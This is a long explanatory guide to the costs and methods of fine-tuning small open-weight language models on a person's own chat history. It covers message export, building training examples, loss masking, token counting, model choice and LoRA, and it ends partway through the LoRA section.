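# Fine-tuning small open language models on personal chat history: what training and hosting cost

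## What the job involves and where the money goes

Fine-tuning a language model on personal chat history means training a model that already writes fluent text a little further on one person's messages, until its replies resemble that person's. Hobbyists took this up in 2023, after Meta released LLaMA, a family of models that people could train on rented machines. Some want a chatbot that imitates themselves or their friends, some want help drafting replies in their own voice, and some want a record that relatives can talk to later. They train on messages exported from Apple Messages, WhatsApp, Telegram and other services. The computing costs little, less than $5 according to *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). Preparing the messages, repeating failed runs and keeping the finished model available take more time and often more money.

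### What a model is and what fine-tuning changes

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to imitate its lead author, whose 2,400-word autobiography came to about 3,300 tokens. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 72,652 private messages that one volunteer had accumulated over ten years, which made 1.16 million training tokens, or about 16 per message. Most cost estimates start with the token count, because commercial providers charge by the token and the length of a training run depends on the number of tokens.

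The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. A model labelled "8B" has eight billion of them. A model with more parameters takes more memory and stores more facts. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) puts a model of 175 billion parameters at over 300 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of several data-centre processors. A model of a few billion runs on a laptop or a phone but holds only a fraction of the larger model's knowledge. "Small" here means roughly 0.5 to 30 billion parameters, which one consumer machine can run.

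An open-weight model has parameters, or weights, that anyone may download, run and modify, subject to the model's licence. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families are examples. With ChatGPT and Gemini, the model stays on the company's computers, and customers send text and get text back. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their own models, but the customer rents the result and never holds a copy.

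Many open-weight models come in two versions. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. An instruct model has been trained further on requests paired with answers, and it responds in a chat format. Willison describes an early case from 2023 in *14 items tagged “fine-tuning”*, a log on his blog. Databricks gave this training to GPT-J, a 2021 model that was very hard to talk to in its raw form, and the result felt much more like ChatGPT.

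Fine-tuning on messages uses the same mechanism as the original training. The software feeds in a conversation up to some point, reads off the probability the model assigns to the token the person typed next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. It minimises the sum, over all the person's tokens, of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token typed and x₁ … xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. Suppose the person types "soz", and before fine-tuning the model gives that word a probability of 2%, against 40% for "sorry". The penalty for that token is −ln 0.02, about 3.9. If training raises the probability of "soz" to 30%, the penalty falls to 1.2. Many thousands of these adjustments move the model towards the person's abbreviations, punctuation and length of reply. An epoch is one full pass through the examples, and Guo and colleagues ran two. The model has as many parameters afterwards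 as before, and if the training changes them in place, each token takes as much computation as it did before.

The model learns to produce the person's likely next message, which may not be helpful. Willison describes how Ross Lazerowitz paid $83.20 in 2023 to tune a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 140,000 of his own messages from the workplace chat service Slack. When he told it to write a 500-word blog post, its output was "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning" instead of the post.

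### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

A rough imitation of someone's writing requires no training. The simplest method is to paste sample messages into the prompt, perhaps with a description of the person, and tell the model to reply in the same style. This takes minutes to set up, but the model has to read the samples again for every reply, which adds to the cost of each one. The results are mixed. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested models on 400 ordinary writers of emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts, and found that models given a few samples still struggled to reproduce an individual's style. The study did not use fine-tuning because most users can supply only a few samples and a separate model for each user costs too much. The first reason does not apply to someone with ten years of messages, and the second matters mainly to a company with many customers.

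With retrieval, software searches the archive before each reply for passages that resemble the current conversation and adds them to the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues split an archive of 434,085 messages into chunks of 500 tokens and fetched 50 chunks each time. Their prompts were about 31,000 tokens long, including 25,000 tokens of old messages. Each call to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since deprecated, cost 3.9 cents, or $39 per thousand calls. At the same rate, a prompt with the instructions, the personal profile and the autobiography but no old messages would have cost about three quarters of a cent. The price therefore depends mainly on the number of passages fetched. Wellyanto and colleagues chose 50 without testing other values, while Guo and colleagues fetched five.

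A fine-tuned model processes the archive during training, so later prompts need only the recent conversation and a line or two of instruction. On a home machine, there is no charge per token, only the cost of electricity. On a rented machine, the cost of a reply depends on how many replies the rent is spread across. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on published authors' books used, on average, 583 times as many tokens as putting examples in a prompt. But the examples have to be sent again for every reply, so after about 583 replies, prompting has used as many tokens as the training did.

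The methods produce different things, so cost per reply alone can't settle the choice between them. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in ten different tones, using 500 to 700 sample exchanges for each. A second model matched 96.3% of the replies to the right tone. They also tuned Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its original training had ended, and it correctly answered 11% of questions about facts in those articles.

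The gap is due partly to the format of the training data and the kind of fact being taught, not just to a natural divide between style and facts. Across about 4,000 further runs, Zhao and colleagues found that question-and-answer pairs taught facts far better than articles did, that numbers were harder to teach than categories, and that facts about the outside world were no harder than facts about a character the model was meant to play. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, found the same effect of format in open-weight models of about 7B parameters. On four-option questions about events of 2024, the untuned models scored 28–33%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Training on the raw text brought them to 32–39%, retrieval to 65–75%, and training on similar questions with their answers to 81–88%.

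A chat archive contains few questions of that kind. Most facts in it are mentioned in passing and half stated, between people who already know them. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a model must be trained on a new fact repeatedly, in varied wordings, to learn it, and that learning new facts makes it more likely to invent others. In the experiments in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), whether a model could produce a fact it had learned depended on the form of the request and the forms used in training. Looking up a date, an address or the name of someone's sister is safer than relying on the model to recall it.

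Guo and colleagues compared fine-tuning, retrieval, a more structured memory, and combinations of these using one volunteer's real messages. They built five imitations of the volunteer from one 7B model, and seven acquaintances ranked the replies to 60 prompts. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and phrasing matter, while retrieval or memory contributed more on opinions and preferences. Asked about favourite films, the tuned model gave a short reply in the volunteer's style, while the retrieval version named *The Lord of the Rings* in generic wording. A combination did best overall, beating fine-tuning alone in 61% of pairings. The study covers only one volunteer and one small model, but the pattern fits Shi and colleagues' results from adding a memory system to a tuned 8B model. Judges' ratings of how human that model seemed rose from 3.50 to 4.17 out of 7 on personal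 topics but fell from 3.48 to 3.19 on general ones, and it sometimes brought up remembered details where they did not belong.

Those comparisons still leave out the option most people have to hand, a much stronger commercial model with access to the archive. Shi and colleagues found that tuned small models passed for the person more often than prompted commercial models, but they gave the commercial models only one sample chat of 15 to 38 messages to copy. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that had far more material to draw on and no fine-tuning. In a chat game, the lead author's friends picked it over another friend who was imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, which is too few rounds to rule out luck. Players noticed that it used too many emojis and repeated phrases, and when someone mentioned a trip to New Orleans that the lead author had been on, the system did not take up the subject.

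That is enough for many purposes. Someone who needs a few dozen drafts a week, will correct them before sending, and doesn't mind a company's servers processing the messages has little reason to fine-tune a model. *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (MacRumors, 2026) describes a ready-made alternative, an OpenAI plugin available since August 2026 that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages, draft replies and send them. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) points out that nobody else in those conversations has to agree. Fine-tuning becomes worthwhile when the main goal is to reproduce the person's voice, when the readers know the person well, when the messages must stay on a private machine, or when the user needs thousands of replies.

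### One project from start to finish

*Replacing my best friends with an LLM* (Miller, April 2023) describes the whole job. The model and tools it used are now outdated, but the steps are the same today. Izzy Miller and five college friends had kept a group chat going for seven years. A Mac stores Apple Messages in an ordinary database file, so Miller could extract 488,000 messages with a query and replace the phone numbers with names. Miller treated a four-hour gap as the start of a new conversation. Each training example combined an instruction (who the model was to be, and who else was in the chat) with the latest messages and the reply the friend had actually sent. Miller trained one model to play everybody, which seemed easier and cheaper than training one per friend and more likely to capture how they talked to each other. The model was LLaMA 7B, and the training code came from Alpaca,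 a Stanford project that had turned LLaMA into a chat assistant. Training took a few hours on a rented server with four A100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors of the time. Miller then hosted the model on Modal, a cloud service that starts a machine when a request comes in and stops it afterwards, and built a web page that looked like Apple's app so that the friends could join in.

The rental was "a few bucks an hour", and Miller paid with $100 of credit left over from an old project. Hosting needed only one smaller processor, but Miller decided against keeping it ready all the time because of the expense, so the friends waited a few minutes for the model to load at the start of each session. The settings kept the machine on for 20 minutes after the last request, so Miller paid for more than 20 minutes even when a chat lasted two. Miller offered to do the same job for other people for a few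 hundred dollars. A few hours of rental would cost far less than that, so most of the price was for labour.

One of Miller's observations fits poorly with the research on teaching facts by fine-tuning. The model knew whom the friends were dating and the name of their college landlord, and Miller, who had considered adding retrieval, found it unnecessary. Fine-tuning may have worked here because seven years of gossip repeats the same few facts in many different wordings. The model was also built for fun, and nobody counted its mistakes.

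### WeClone

The free package WeClone, by a developer who goes by xming521, now includes much of what Miller assembled by hand. AlternativeTo's software directory entry, *WeClone*, listed about 17,900 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The user exports chats from Telegram and copies them into a folder. The program removes phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and similar details, though its developer does not promise that it catches them all. By default, it also drops any sentence containing a word on the user's blocklist. It then builds the training examples and tunes a model, by default Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. It uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by training a small add-on and leaving the model itself unchanged. The user can try the result in a browser, and a local server can connect it to a chatbot on Telegram, Discord or Slack.

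The instructions describe the 7B model's performance as average and recommend 14B or more. They also advise against group chats, which Miller used. A tuned model loses the ability to call outside tools such as a calendar or a web search, so the user has to switch those off. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a similar problem in a commercial model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that followed instructions less well after fine-tuning on survey answers.

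### The costs to count

WeClone removes most of the programming, but users still have to prepare the data, and hardware rental bills don't include the time that takes. For the archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used, which had 2,949 correspondents, the lead author matched accounts belonging to the same person by hand. He also removed sensitive conversations, which meant rereading exchanges with former partners and with friends who had since died.

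Providers charge for training by the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor in use for one hour. They also sell time at a lower spot price on machines they may take back at short notice. The bill usually covers more than one successful run. Guo and colleagues found that training all the parameters made the model substantially worse, and used LoRA instead. Shi and colleagues needed a small panel of testers to choose a model and settings before the main study. A home user faces the same trial and error over epochs, filters and model size, and pays the same rate for the bad runs as for the good one.

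Anyone who would rather own the machine needs a graphics card with enough memory (VRAM), which limits the size of model it can train or run. WeClone's *Hardware Requirements* lists about 16 gigabytes for the default 7B model. The same card can serve the model after training, which spreads the card's price over both jobs.

Hosting is a recurring cost. A finished model has to be loaded on a machine before anyone can use it, and that machine costs money whether or not the model is generating text. Keeping the model current costs more, because a tuned model needs another training run to take in last month's messages, whereas an archive with retrieval can use them as soon as the software has indexed them. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service with hundreds of users has to train, store and update a model for each of them.

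Each reply from a tuned model costs (T/m + H)/n, where T is the total one-off cost of getting a working model, including failed runs, m is the number of months it stays in use, H is the monthly cost of keeping it available, and n is the number of replies a month. Prompting a commercial model involves almost no T or H and costs a fixed amount per reply. At the 3.9 cents that Wellyanto and colleagues paid per reply, twenty replies a day cost about $23 a month, so a tuned model saves money only if T/m + H is less than that. If T is $20 and the model lasts a year, T/m is under $2 a month, and whether the model saves money depends almost entirely on H.

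## Turning exported messages into training examples

A messaging app stores a list of single messages mixed with reactions, links and photos. The archive's owner has to turn this list into examples of conversations and replies. The conversion takes little computing, but the owner's choices affect how the model behaves and how many tokens it has to process.

### Getting the messages out of the app

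Apple Messages keeps its history in a SQLite database, the file Miller queried, which free software can open once the user grants Full Disk Access in the Mac's privacy settings. Reading the file correctly is harder than opening it, since Apple publishes no guide to it. *Apple iMessage Databases on macOS and iOS* (2026), a reference compiled partly by automation from other programmers' findings, describes several problems. On macOS Ventura and later, the column for a message's text may be empty because Apple now stores many messages in a second, encoded column, so a simple query misses them. Each reaction, such as a heart or a thumbs-up, has its own row and looks like a message. One friend may appear under two to four identifiers, such as a phone number and an email address, and a program that ignores this can treat one friend as several people. The free tool *imessage-exporter* decodes the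 encoded text and saves the conversations as text files or web pages.

Telegram's desktop program can export one chat or all of them, either as web pages or as JSON, a structured text format that scripts read easily, according to Telegram's *Chat Export Tool, Better Notifications and More*. In *I Fine-Tuned an LLM With My Telegram Chat History*, Alex (2024) used this tool to collect five years of messages from 466 chats. Since March 2026, paying Telegram users have been able to turn off forwarding, screenshots and the saving of media in a one-to-one chat.

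WhatsApp's export is more limited. It covers one chat at a time, works only on the phone and produces a text file with a time on each line, according to the Mind.com team's *How to export a WhatsApp chat (2026)*. WhatsApp has reportedly not offered it in Germany since 2019. In *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025), WhatsApp announced a setting that lets one person in a chat stop the others from exporting it or using its messages for AI features. The export also has a message limit, but guides disagree on the number. Make Tech Easier's *How to Export and Back Up Your WhatsApp Chat History* gives 40,000 messages without media and 10,000 with media, while Periskope, which sells WhatsApp tools to businesses, gives 100,000. The export keeps the most recent messages, so anyone with a long chat can check for missing messages by comparing the first date in the file with the first date on the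 phone.

WeChat is the hardest of the four. LangChain's *WeChat*, a page from the makers of a toolkit for building on language models, describes a workaround for people who need no more than a few hundred messages, which is to copy up to 100 at a time from the desktop app and paste them into a file. An archive the size of Miller's, with 488,000 messages, would take nearly 5,000 rounds. Some programs decrypt WeChat's database, but Tencent, which owns WeChat, has demanded that GitHub remove a batch of them.

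### From single messages to conversations

The following invented export shows what the preparation has to deal with. Dana owns the archive and Tom is a friend.

| Time | Sender | Content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 6 March, 23:40 | Tom | night! | Last message of the previous conversation |
| Sat 7 March, 18:02 | Tom | you still coming tonight | Start of a new conversation |
| 18:03 | Tom | we're at the pub from 8 | Merge with the message above |
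| 18:05 | Dana | ye | Start of Dana's first reply |
| 18:05 | Dana | soz running late | Merge with the message above |
| 18:06 | Tom | (thumbs-up reaction) | Delete |
| 18:10 | Tom | (link to a map) | Replace with "[link]" |
| 18:10 | Tom | this one | Merge with the message above |
| 18:12 | Dana | oh nice, save me a seat | Dana's second reply |

People often spread one thought over several messages. If the software treated each message as a separate turn, it would present "soz running late" as Dana's answer to her own "ye". The usual solution is to merge consecutive messages from one sender and put a separator between them. WeClone's *Data Preprocessing* describes merging whatever one person sends within an adjustable time window. WeClone separates Chinese messages with a comma and English ones with a vertical bar. If the person also types commas, a comma no longer shows where one message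 ended. Shi and colleagues used a special marker that never occurs in ordinary text, and Alex put three angle brackets before every message. With an unmistakable marker, the chat program can split the model's output into separate messages and send them one after another, as the owner would.

The next step is to divide the history into conversations. Shi and colleagues started a new one after any gap of more than six hours. Miller used four hours and preferred joining unrelated conversations to cutting real ones short, because members of a group chat often take a long time to answer. Any fixed limit will divide some conversations in the wrong place. If Tom asks about dinner at 9 a.m. and Dana answers after work at 5:30 p.m., a six-hour limit puts her answer in a new conversation with nothing before it. The software can drop replies that open a conversation, unless the owner also wants the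 model to start chats.

Simple scripts skip this step and pair each message with the one after it. An answer in *Preprocessing WhatsApp for style cloning*, a thread on the forum of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, recommends including several earlier turns instead. Without them, "this one" could refer to a pub, a film or a flat, and the safest guess at Dana's answer is something short that fits all three. Training on many such pairs pushes a model towards replies of one or two words.

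Even a whole conversation leaves out what the participants already knew. Alex trained on complete sessions, and the model still had trouble with "yo, so?" and with questions about weekend plans. Shi and colleagues noticed that their tuned models sometimes changed the subject abruptly. They suspected the training data, because real messages often respond to events outside the chat. Missing photos create the same problem on a smaller scale, but a placeholder such as "[photo]" at least shows the model that Dana's "omg gorgeous" was a response to something.

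### Choosing what to keep

Shi and colleagues removed spam-like conversations, repetitive phrases, very long messages and exchanges in which one side wrote nearly everything. Months of automated delivery notices with an occasional "thanks" from the owner add many tokens to the training data but almost nothing useful for the model to learn. WeClone also deletes links by default.

Slow Data's *LLMs are a strong baseline for shitposting*, a blog post about a joke bot for a group of friends, describes a much harsher filter. The author exported about a million messages from the chat service Discord, most of which were noise such as single words, links and GIFs. The filter kept only the 10,000 or so that had drawn enough reactions from the group. Each became the reply in a training example, with the few messages before it as context. This suits a joke bot, although the author suspects that the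 filter also removed dry humour. It would work badly for imitating a person, because a model trained only on someone's most popular messages would not learn how they write routine ones, such as agreeing to lunch.

Deciding what to do with short replies is harder. Alex had to select which of the model's replies to show because so many were something like "busy" or "ok", as in real chats. Deleting all such replies from the training data would make the model chattier than its owner, so a possible compromise is to keep a fraction of the identical ones.

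### Adding names and dates

Each example also needs a line that tells the model whom it is playing, whom it is writing to and when. Shi and colleagues put the current date and the person's name at the top of the prompt, and a date, time and sender before each turn of the sample conversation. People write differently to a boss than to a sister, and Alex's model, which was given names, learned what particular pairs of people usually discussed, such as work with one friend. Dates matter in a long archive because a person's spelling can change between their teens and adulthood, and some of the data that Shi and colleagues used ran from 2015 to 2025.

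With a slash as the separator, the invented conversation becomes two examples in the format that Shi and colleagues used, which has one reply per example:

| Example | What the model reads | The reply it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date: 7 March 2026. You are Dana, texting your friend Tom. Tom: you still coming tonight / we're at the pub from 8 | ye / soz running late |
| 2 | Date: 7 March 2026. You are Dana, texting your friend Tom. Tom: you still coming tonight / we're at the pub from 8. Dana: ye / soz running late. Tom: [link] / this one | oh nice, save me a seat |

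The finished model should get prompts in the same form, because it learned to write as Dana after that kind of opening.

In a group chat, any of several people could speak next, so each example has to name the one to imitate. Miller, for instance, told the model to respond as Izzy and described the tone (no filter, plenty of rudeness, all in good fun). The messages after the instruction included their senders' names. Changing the name in the instruction produces examples for the other members. Without a name, the model would be trained on similar conversations continued by different people and learn a blend of them.

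Group chats also fit awkwardly into the standard chat formats, in which a user and an assistant take turns. The other members have to share the user's side, with their names written into the text. Even one-to-one chats can break the alternation. According to the Hugging Face thread, one WhatsApp project removed its check for alternating speakers because real conversations kept failing it.

### Setting aside recent months

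Before making any examples, the owner should set aside the most recent months for testing. Testing on a random tenth of the finished examples would be worse, because replies from the same conversation would end up in both the training and test sets. The model might be trained on Dana's first reply about the pub and then tested on her second. A good score could then come partly from memorising details of that conversation, as well as from learning her style. Splitting by date also matches how the owner will use the model, on conversations that take place after training.

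*imessage-exporter* accepts a start and an end date, so the owner can make one export for training and another for testing. A short script can divide a Telegram or WhatsApp file in the same way. Holding out three months of a five-year history reserves 5% of the period for testing. If the finished system will also use retrieval, its searchable archive has to leave out those months during the test, or the system may retrieve the real reply and give it to the model. After choosing a model and settings, the owner can include the recent months in a final training run, but no unseen messages will then remain for testing the result.

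### Training on the owner's replies only

The model needs Tom's messages as context, but it should learn to write only Dana's. Loss masking does this by limiting the loss, the penalty that training reduces, to Dana's replies. The software multiplies each token's loss by 1 if the token belongs to one of her replies and by 0 otherwise, then averages over the tokens in her replies. Tom's words still influence the result because the predictions for Dana's tokens depend on the text before them. The marker that ends Dana's turn has to count as part of her reply, or the model will not learn when to stop.

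The programmer gives every token outside the replies the label −100, which the training software ignores. An answer in *Is this a common/reasonable recipe for full finetuning Qwen3.5-4B?*, another Hugging Face thread, warns that a popular training tool may train on every token, depending on its version. A model trained that way can start writing both sides of the conversation, so Dana's imitation might answer Tom and then write his next message too. Printing one example with its labels before the run will show whether they are set correctly.

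Alex deliberately used a looser mask that excluded the speakers' names from the loss but included everyone's replies, so the model could also play Alex's friends. Alex later thought that focusing on one person might have worked better, but did not try it.

### Counting the tokens

Masking hardly reduces the computation, because the model still has to process the masked tokens to predict the others. Shi and colleagues' full datasets averaged about 13,000 examples per person, each with 571.5 tokens of input and 19.7 tokens of reply. That makes 13,000 × 591.2, or 7.7 million tokens, slightly less than the 8.3 million they report. An extra 50 tokens of formatting per example would explain the difference, and would also bring their 4,000-example datasets from 2.2 million tokens to the reported 2.4 million.

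Replies make up 3.3% of the 7.7 million tokens, or about 256,000. Shi and colleagues ran three epochs on the full datasets, so the model processed about 25 million tokens, including about 770,000 from replies. Much of the rest was repeated text, as in the second table above, where example 2 contains all of example 1.

Training on all of Dana's replies in a conversation at once avoids this. The model's prediction for each token depends only on the tokens before it, so one pass through the conversation gives the penalty for every reply, with the same context it would have had in its own example. If Dana replies k times and each exchange (Tom's turn and her answer) has the same length, separate examples contain 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 exchanges, while the undivided conversation contains k. This reduces the number of tokens by a factor of (k + 1)/2. With ten exchanges of 20 tokens from Tom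 and 20 from Dana, the total drops from 2,200 to 400, and the share of tokens the model is trained to predict rises from 9% to 50%.

The saving could be larger for the 13,000-example datasets. If the friends wrote about as much as the owners did, the 13,000 replies and the messages they answered would total roughly 512,000 tokens. Grouping them into conversations of 15 replies and adding a 100-token instruction to each conversation would bring the total to about 600,000 tokens, a thirteenth of the 7.7 million. The saving is smaller for archives of short chats. Alex's sessions averaged 8.5 messages in total, so the owner might have two to four replies in each, which would reduce the token count by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5.

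Combining replies also means the training software adjusts the model less often. Shi and colleagues processed eight examples before each adjustment, which gives 1,625 adjustments per epoch with 13,000 examples. Grouping the same archive into 867 conversations of 15 replies would give only 108. The owner would probably need smaller batches or more epochs, and extra epochs would cancel part of the saving.

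Long conversations may also exceed the length limit set for training, which was 1,024 tokens in Alex's case. If the software cuts off the end, it discards the latest replies. It is safer to divide a long conversation beforehand and repeat a few earlier messages at the start of each later part.

### How much data is enough

Shi and colleagues trained the same 8B model on 500, 4,000 and about 13,000 examples and gave each version a memory system. Testers who chatted with these versions took them for the real person in 25%, 35% and 44% of conversations, respectively. The best prompted commercial model also scored 25%, so 500 examples did about as well as prompting. The standard errors are four to five points, so either step up in size could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the smallest and largest datasets.

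However, the datasets differed in more than size. The 500-example datasets went back no further than 2023, while the largest went back to 2015, and the model made five passes through the small sets but three through the large ones. As a rough guide, 500 replies is a minimum and a few thousand is a better target. Someone who sends 20 replies a day produces 4,000 in less than seven months.

An archive of 300 messages falls well short of the minimum. Half of them may come from the other person, and merging might reduce the owner's half to 100 replies. Holding out a tenth of those would leave ten replies for the test, too few to tell a good model from a bad one. LangChain's page suggests using a few hundred messages either for fine-tuning or as samples in a prompt, and at this size the prompt is the better choice. The 300 messages would total 4,800 tokens at 16 tokens each, the average in the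 archive Guo and colleagues used. Sending them all with every request would cost about 0.6 cents per reply at the rate Wellyanto and colleagues paid. The owner can keep saving messages and train a model once there are enough.

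## Choosing a model and fitting its training into one graphics card

Once the examples are ready, the owner must pick a model whose training fits in the graphics card's memory. Cards sold for home use have roughly 8 to 32 GB. Ordinary fine-tuning of an 8B model needs more than 128 GB. LoRA reduces that to about 18 GB, and QLoRA, which also compresses the model, to about 8 GB.

### Models available in December 2026

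Recent open-weight models come in two designs. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, in each layer, and a small router sends each token through a few of them. This design runs faster than a dense model of the same size, but all the experts have to be in memory.

The scores below come from *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The memory column gives the estimated size of the weights when each is stored in 4 bits, assuming 0.55 GB per billion parameters for the larger models and 0.7 GB per billion for the 7B model.

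| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 4 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 35B | 3B | 19 GB | 300 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | 26B | 5.4B | 14 GB | 300 |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 30B | 30B | 17 GB | 268 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B (OpenBMB) | 15B | 2.8B | 8 GB | 264 |
| K2 Horizon 7B (Institute of Foundation Models) | 7B | 7B | 5 GB | 256 |
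| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31B | 31B | 17 GB | 253 |

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that many developers had been waiting for a 27B successor to the dense Qwen3.8-27B, and that Alibaba has promised more small Qwen4 models. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion parameters for the new model, not the 35 billion in its name. According to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, about 20 billion of the extra parameters belong to a lookup table for short runs of tokens, and 2 billion help the model predict several tokens at once. At 16 bits per parameter, the whole model would take up 114 GB of disk.

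For smaller cards, Google also makes Gemma 4 12B. *Google's New Gemma 4 12B AI Model Is Built for Laptops* (Torres, 2026) places it between the phone-sized E4B and a 26B mixture of experts. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.5 series includes 4B and 9B models. On 30 November, the research institute Ai2 released five even smaller models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters (Ai2, *Introducing Olmicro*).

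A high score in the table is a poor guide to how well a model can learn to text like Dana, because the tests cover software engineering, physics, spreadsheets and similar work. Learning a tone takes much less capability. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained a 1B Llama model to answer questions conversationally and tested its tone with a readability formula. With only 100 training examples, over 90% of its answers passed under most settings. An 8B model learned the tone at about the same pace, though its answers were slightly closer in meaning to the correct ones. Passing that test is far easier than satisfying a friend who knows how Dana writes, and WeClone's advice to use a model of 14B or more is for the harder task.

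Size matters more for what the model knows, and extra computation does not make up for a small size. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for each token, which improves its reasoning but does not help it store more facts, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026).

Licences differ too. Qwen4-35B-A3B, Inkling 2 Mini, Gemma 4 E4B and 31B, and the Ai2 models all use Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify and share them, even commercially. Meta sets its own terms for Llama 3.1, and taskylizard (2025), in *Fine-tuning an abomination based on myself*, had to accept an agreement before downloading it. *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (Dent, 2026) puts "open source" in quotation marks, so that model's licence is worth reading before sharing a tuned copy.

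People who write in languages other than English may also want to check how efficiently a model's tokenizer, the part that cuts text into tokens, handles their language. Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* credits Muse Glimmer with more than 100 languages, but a tokenizer can be inefficient even for a supported language. Schutera (2026), in *TINY_SCHILLER*, measured this on Friedrich Schiller's German plays. An older tokenizer averaged 2.36 characters per token and a newer one 3.14, so the older one needed a third more tokens for the same text, which would make each training run about a third longer. AI Aggregator, a directory of models, also recommends testing messages that switch language halfway through, which many bilingual families write. Running a thousand of one's own messages through each candidate's tokenizer takes a few minutes and shows how many tokens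 each one needs.

### Base or instruct, dense or mixture of experts

An instruct model has already been trained to use the markers that separate turns in a chat, stop at the end of its own turn and follow an instruction such as "You are Dana, texting your friend Tom". It also has habits that fine-tuning must undo, such as writing long, cheerful, well-punctuated answers. A base model has fewer of these habits but must learn the chat format from the owner's examples.

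Shi and colleagues used the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, which learned conversational patterns more reliably than the other models of its size that they tried. bigghis, in *LLM "Chat Like Me" Project*, tuned the base version on Telegram chats. Besides an adapter, bigghis trained the two tables that connect the model to its vocabulary, one for reading tokens and one for choosing them. Each table has 128,256 × 4,096 entries, so this added 1.05 billion trained parameters, 50 times as many as the adapter Shi and colleagues used. The run filled the memory of two 24 GB cards until bigghis changed how the software divided the work between them. No comparison settles which version imitates people better, but an instruct model is safer with a few thousand examples, because fewer of them are needed to teach the format. Ai2 released Olmicro only as base models (*Olmicro*, 2026).

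Many recent instruct models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. TrustList gives four settings for this in Qwen4-35B-A3B, including "off". Off is the right setting here, in training and afterwards, because the examples contain no reasoning and short chat replies don't need it.

The main reason to choose a mixture of experts is speed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), Inkling 2 Mini matched the dense Qwen3.8-27B on the company's test suite and took 9 minutes per task, compared with 38 for the Qwen model. But the design makes training harder. The standard 4-bit library compresses only two-dimensional matrices, and Inkling 2 Mini stores its experts as three-dimensional blocks. According to Unsloth's *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide*, the library therefore leaves the experts at 16 bits,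 and the model takes up 47.8 GiB before training begins (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). For a first attempt, a dense instruct model of 7 to 12 billion parameters is simpler to train and fits on a cheaper card.

### Where 128 GB goes

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, and the software has to keep several numbers for each one. The usual method, Adam, adjusts a parameter θ according to its gradient g, which measures how the loss would change if θ changed slightly. Adam smooths the gradient over time by keeping two running averages:

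m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

The average m gives the recent direction, and dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients. The usual formula also corrects both averages for starting at zero. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, ε prevents division by zero, and the learning rate η scales every step.

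Training software commonly stores each parameter twice, once at 16 bits (2 bytes) for computing and once at 32 bits (4 bytes) so that tiny changes aren't lost to rounding. The gradient takes another 2 bytes, and m and v take 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for 8 billion parameters.

### How LoRA works

Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices. A layer multiplies its input by such a matrix, W₀, to get its output, and fine-tuning replaces W₀ with a slightly different matrix W. LoRA, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, leaves W₀ frozen and builds the difference from two thin matrices:

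W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has p rows and q columns, then B has p rows and r columns, and A has r rows and q columns. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, but B and A together contain only r(p + q) adjustable numbers instead of pq. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 8, that is 65,536 instead of 16.8 million.

The small rank limits what the correction can do. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns each number into a fixed pattern of changes to the output. At rank 8, the correction to each matrix can respond to eight features of the conversation and move the output in eight directions. That would be very little for learning a new language, but a person's texting habits are mostly consistent shifts, such as shorter replies, less punctuation and "soz" for "sorry".

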